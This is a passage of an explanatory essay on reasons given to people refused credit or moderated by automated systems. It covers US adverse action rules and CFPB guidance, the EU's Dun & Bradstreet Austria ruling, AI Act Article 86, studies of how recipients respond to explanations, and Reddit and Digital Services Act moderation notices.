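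A large field experiment on Facebook shows that researchers can also measure control by its results. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) gave users a simple interface that prompted them to choose their news sources actively. The prompt made the sources they followed less partisan, and the study's interventions brought those sources closer to users' stated preferences. The interface did not list inferred interests, and it asked people to make a choice, whereas Instagram users have to open the list themselves. In a similar experiment with "Your Algorithm", researchers could ask people what they want from their feed and check some weeks later whether the feeds of those with access to the list had moved closer to what they wanted.

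## Reasons given to people judged by a classifier

Instagram users who dislike a recommendation can remove a topic or scroll on. People have fewer options when a bank turns them down or a platform removes their post. They need to know which facts about them the system used if they want to contest the decision, and which changes would be enough to get a different result next time.

### What American lenders must disclose

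In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give consumers specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell them that they can ask for the reasons. Lenders must do this within 30 days of receiving a complete application. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

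*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these notices, requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe factors they actually considered or scored, and not to omit any principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

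The rule therefore demands faithfulness but accepts very little detail. It also leaves lenders some choice over how to select the reasons. The commentary describes two methods for systems that add up points. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and report the largest shortfalls. One uses the average among applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Here is a made-up lender with a pass mark of 95:

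| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 33 | 45 | 51 |
| Debt | 22 | 38 | 36 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 65 | 95 | 101 |

Debt is the main reason under the first method, with a shortfall of 16 points against 12 for payment history. Payment history is the main reason under the second, with 18 points against 14 for debt. The choice of average matters for the same reason that the choice of baseline matters for SHAP. A lender that scores three factors can name them all, but if it scores 30 and gives four reasons, the method may determine whether a factor appears in the letter at all.

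### An accurate reason that does not help

Suppose the letter correctly gives "debt" and "payment history" as the principal reasons. The applicant spends a year paying off the debt, which raises the points for that factor from 22 to the maximum of 40. The new total is 83, and the lender refuses again. The applicant could not tell from the letter how far they were from passing, or that paying off the debt would not be enough.

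The applicant cannot undo a missed payment and can only wait. If the lender stops counting missed payments after two years and this adds 15 points, an applicant who has also cleared the debt will score 98 and pass. A more useful letter would have explained that clearing the debt would not lead to approval until the missed payments were two years old.

Even that advice could fail, because one action can change several inputs, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. An applicant who moves to a cheaper flat to pay off the debt sooner might lose all 10 points for length of residence and end up with 88.

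The lender may also change its standards. If it raises the pass mark to 100 before the applicant returns, 98 points will no longer be enough. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju found in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that updating a model can invalidate the changes recommended under the old one. They propose searching for changes that would still work if the model shifted somewhat. Such advice is safer, but the applicant may have to aim well above the current pass mark. A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, though it would then risk approving applicants whom its new model would rightly reject.

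### The American rules in 2026

These duties still apply in 2026, but the CFPB's guidance on how they apply to complex models has changed. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) concluded that lenders had to give accurate reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify the specific reasons. A second circular, from 2023, said that the notices help prevent and identify discrimination, because lenders have to explain their decisions, and that they help consumers improve their credit status or correct a lender's mistakes.

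In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025), notes that guidance is generally non-binding and says the CFPB is limiting its enforcement to what the law requires, partly because other federal and state authorities have overlapping powers. NCLC (2025), a centre for consumer lawyers, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. An applicant who receives a vague letter therefore still has legal grounds for complaint, but is less likely to get help from the CFPB.

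The CFPB may since have returned to its earlier position on complex models. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a risk-management company, reports that under a May 2026 circular, lenders that use such models must still give specific, accurate reasons for a refusal.

A later change to Regulation B took effect in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* does not list the refusal notice among the main changes, but Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact to find discriminatory lending under the Act. Refusal letters are a poor substitute for that analysis, because one applicant cannot see how the lender treated everyone else. For example, a letter that accurately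 gives "length of residence" as the reason for refusal does not show whether that factor excludes one ethnic group more often than another.

PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. It adds that when a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. Knowing where the record came from helps people contest errors in it.

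The same month, the campaign group Better Markets criticised a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, for not addressing models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Regulation B already provides much of this on paper, so the group's proposal for independent audits of lending models would add more.

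Colorado will require banks to disclose more of the facts behind a decision than the federal rules do. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Seeing the data would help the made-up applicant find a payment that the bank had wrongly recorded as missed, but it would not by itself show that the applicant was 30 points short.

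### A refused phone contract in Austria

European law treats these explanations as a matter of data protection. In the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract for €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The only explanation Dun & Bradstreet gave for her score was that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". The information it gave her, including the score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

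The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough. The firm added nothing, and the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had done its duty. When CK challenged that, a Vienna court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert listed:

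- the personal data behind each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value CK had received for each factor;
- the ranges of data that receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the firm to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which data the firm used and how, so that they can contest the decision. A formula or a full description of every step is not enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The court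 does not require this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, in every case.

For the made-up loan, a lender following that suggestion could write, "With no debt you would have scored 83, and we would still have refused." This is far more useful than the word "debt" alone, but the applicant cannot check whether the 83 is correct. The court's ruling on trade secrets partly addresses this problem. A firm that wants to withhold information must give it to the authority or court, which can compare the explanation with the calculation and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore cannot apply a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

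The ruling is also limited to decisions that rest solely on automated processing. An earlier judgment brought many credit scores within that category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A decision may fall outside the category if a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence. The Court of Justice only interprets the law, so CK's case, which concerned a contract worth €10 a month, went back to Vienna more than five years after her first victory in court.

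### When Article 86 of the AI Act applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions with human involvement. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The trade association Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

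The starting date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is not entirely clear. The high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that an amendment moved the duties for systems such as credit scoring to December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the amendment's wording, the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

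A lender could object that no credit model counts as high-risk yet, because Article 6 of the EU AI Act, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of systems in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. Both readings are arguable, and until a court decides, applicants with a fully automated refusal have a stronger claim under the GDPR.

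### Whether recipients understand, accept or act on a notice

Most experiments with people subject to a decision measure whether the notice seems fair to them. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns and colleagues, 2018) tested several styles of explanation for decisions such as those about loans and insurance. The style mainly affected judgments of fairness when the same person saw more than one style. People who repeatedly saw a single style responded more to the circumstances of the case. Applicants usually receive one letter, so a company that compares several drafts side by side may overestimate how much the wording matters.

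The amount of information can also affect whether people feel adequately informed, as Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) found for automated loan decisions in *There Is Not Enough Information*. Their participants also wanted to know whether a higher value for a factor helped or hurt an application, which American lenders may leave out. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of explanations and of the chance to contest a decision separately, in a loan experiment with 267 people. Explanations made people feel better informed, but the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, so a good explanation does not replace an appeal.

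These ratings do not show that the decision was fair. A lender could raise them by explaining a discriminatory model more fully, as long as readers did not recognise the discrimination. Participants also only imagined being refused, whereas real applicants may be upset, short of money or suspicious of the bank.

There is less evidence on whether explanations help people understand a decision and work out what to do next. Many readers in the disease-risk experiment misunderstood a written counterfactual, so a legally sensible form of explanation may still need careful wording. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh et al., 2023) found that people significantly preferred explanations that listed specific actions, though their preferences also depended on whether the actions were feasible. This preference does not show that the advice leads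 to better choices.

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment that comes closer to measuring real behaviour, though it did not involve refusals. Among more than 400,000 people with student loans, those who received messages that they could view their credit score later had fewer overdue accounts and higher scores than those who did not. The messages may have worked partly as reminders to pay. Still, later financial behaviour is the right outcome to measure, and a lender could do the same with refusal letters by randomly varying the advice and recording who later qualifies for credit.

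### Removed posts on Reddit

People who break a platform's rules can usually try again within minutes, which makes the effect of giving them a reason easier to observe. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) examined a sample of 32 million posts on Reddit, where each community has its own rules and volunteer moderators. Moderators who remove a post can explain why in a reply or a short label, or give no reason.

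The researchers grouped the explanations by topic and found that many taught users about the community's norms. In regression models, explanations were associated with lower odds that a user's later posts would be removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

Moderators chose which removals to explain, so the study does not prove that the explanations caused the improvement, although communities may well benefit from explaining more removals. Suppose moderators mostly explain formatting mistakes and remove spam without explanation. In the made-up figures below, 20% of people with formatting mistakes and 60% of spammers have another post removed, whether or not they receive an explanation.

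| | Formatting mistakes | Spammers | Later removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with an explanation | 80 | 20 | 28 |
| 100 people without one | 20 | 80 | 52 |

The explanations have no effect here, yet people who received them have just over half as many later removals as people who did not. A regression can adjust for recorded differences, such as a user's past activity, but not for everything a moderator noticed. People who stop posting also have no further removals, so an explanation that discourages people from posting could look successful.

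Reddit's most common moderation bot, AutoModerator, applies rules that moderators write, such as a ban on titles without a question mark. An explanation can therefore name the rule that triggered the removal, and the user can fix the title. This is harder with a typical classifier, such as a model that has learned to recognise harassment from examples, because there is no written rule to cite.

A related study, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver and colleagues, 2019), surveyed 907 Reddit users about a recent post removal. Of these users, 37% did not understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again, but the same doubts about who receives explanations apply.

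### Experiments on moderation messages

*Common Sense or Censorship* (Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,870 participants in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants judged a person's or an algorithm's decision to remove hateful or profane comments. The removal message, which was varied at random, contained a specific explanation, a link to the community guidelines or no explanation. Linking to the guidelines made the outcome seem less fair and reduced trust, possibly because readers had to work out for themselves which of many rules applied.

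Participants also found algorithmic moderation more transparent than human moderation, especially when no explanation was given, although they had learned nothing about how the algorithm worked. The experiment measured their opinions about removals, not whether they wrote better comments afterwards.

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a Reddit experiment that measured how people behaved when they were given the reason while they could still change their post. As they wrote, the system checked the draft against rules set by the moderators and could display a message or block the post until they changed it. The randomised test covered 97,616 people in 33 communities over 63 days. The guidance increased the number of posts still up after 72 hours and reduced the number of reports that moderators had to review.

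This is stronger causal evidence than the earlier Reddit study provides, though for a different intervention. Blocking a post can change behaviour even if the poster ignores the text, so the result does not isolate the effect of the text. But unlike most refusal letters, the messages concerned a known rule and arrived before the decision, and the poster could test a correction immediately.

### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

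Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means and the ways to appeal, and it must be precise enough for the user to appeal effectively. Online platforms, except small firms, must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

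The early entries were often too general to meet that aim. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) analysed 156 million statements from two months. One of the most common grounds was that content fell outside the "scope of the platform's service", from which a researcher cannot tell what was wrong with the post. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues, 2024) studied a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure left platforms a great deal of discretion over what they disclosed.

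A platform may send users more detail than it files in the database, so vague entries do not prove that users received vague messages. A well-completed entry is also weak evidence that the user could understand the message. To assess compliance with Article 17, researchers would need the messages themselves and the posts they refer to.

The information on automation is easier to compare. Platforms report whether they detected the content automatically and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that automated systems detected and decided most cases, but that X reported using no automation. In *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million entries from eight large platforms with the companies' transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. A platform's statement that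 a person made the decision therefore needs checking like any other reason.

Even an accurate entry on automation does not explain the classifier's output. Suppose a woman quotes a racist insult to condemn it, and a classifier removes her post. The statement might correctly give hate speech as the ground and describe the decision as fully automated. She would have good reason to suspect that no one had considered the context, which could help her write an appeal. But she would not learn whether the insult triggered the removal, or whether the same post without it would stay up.
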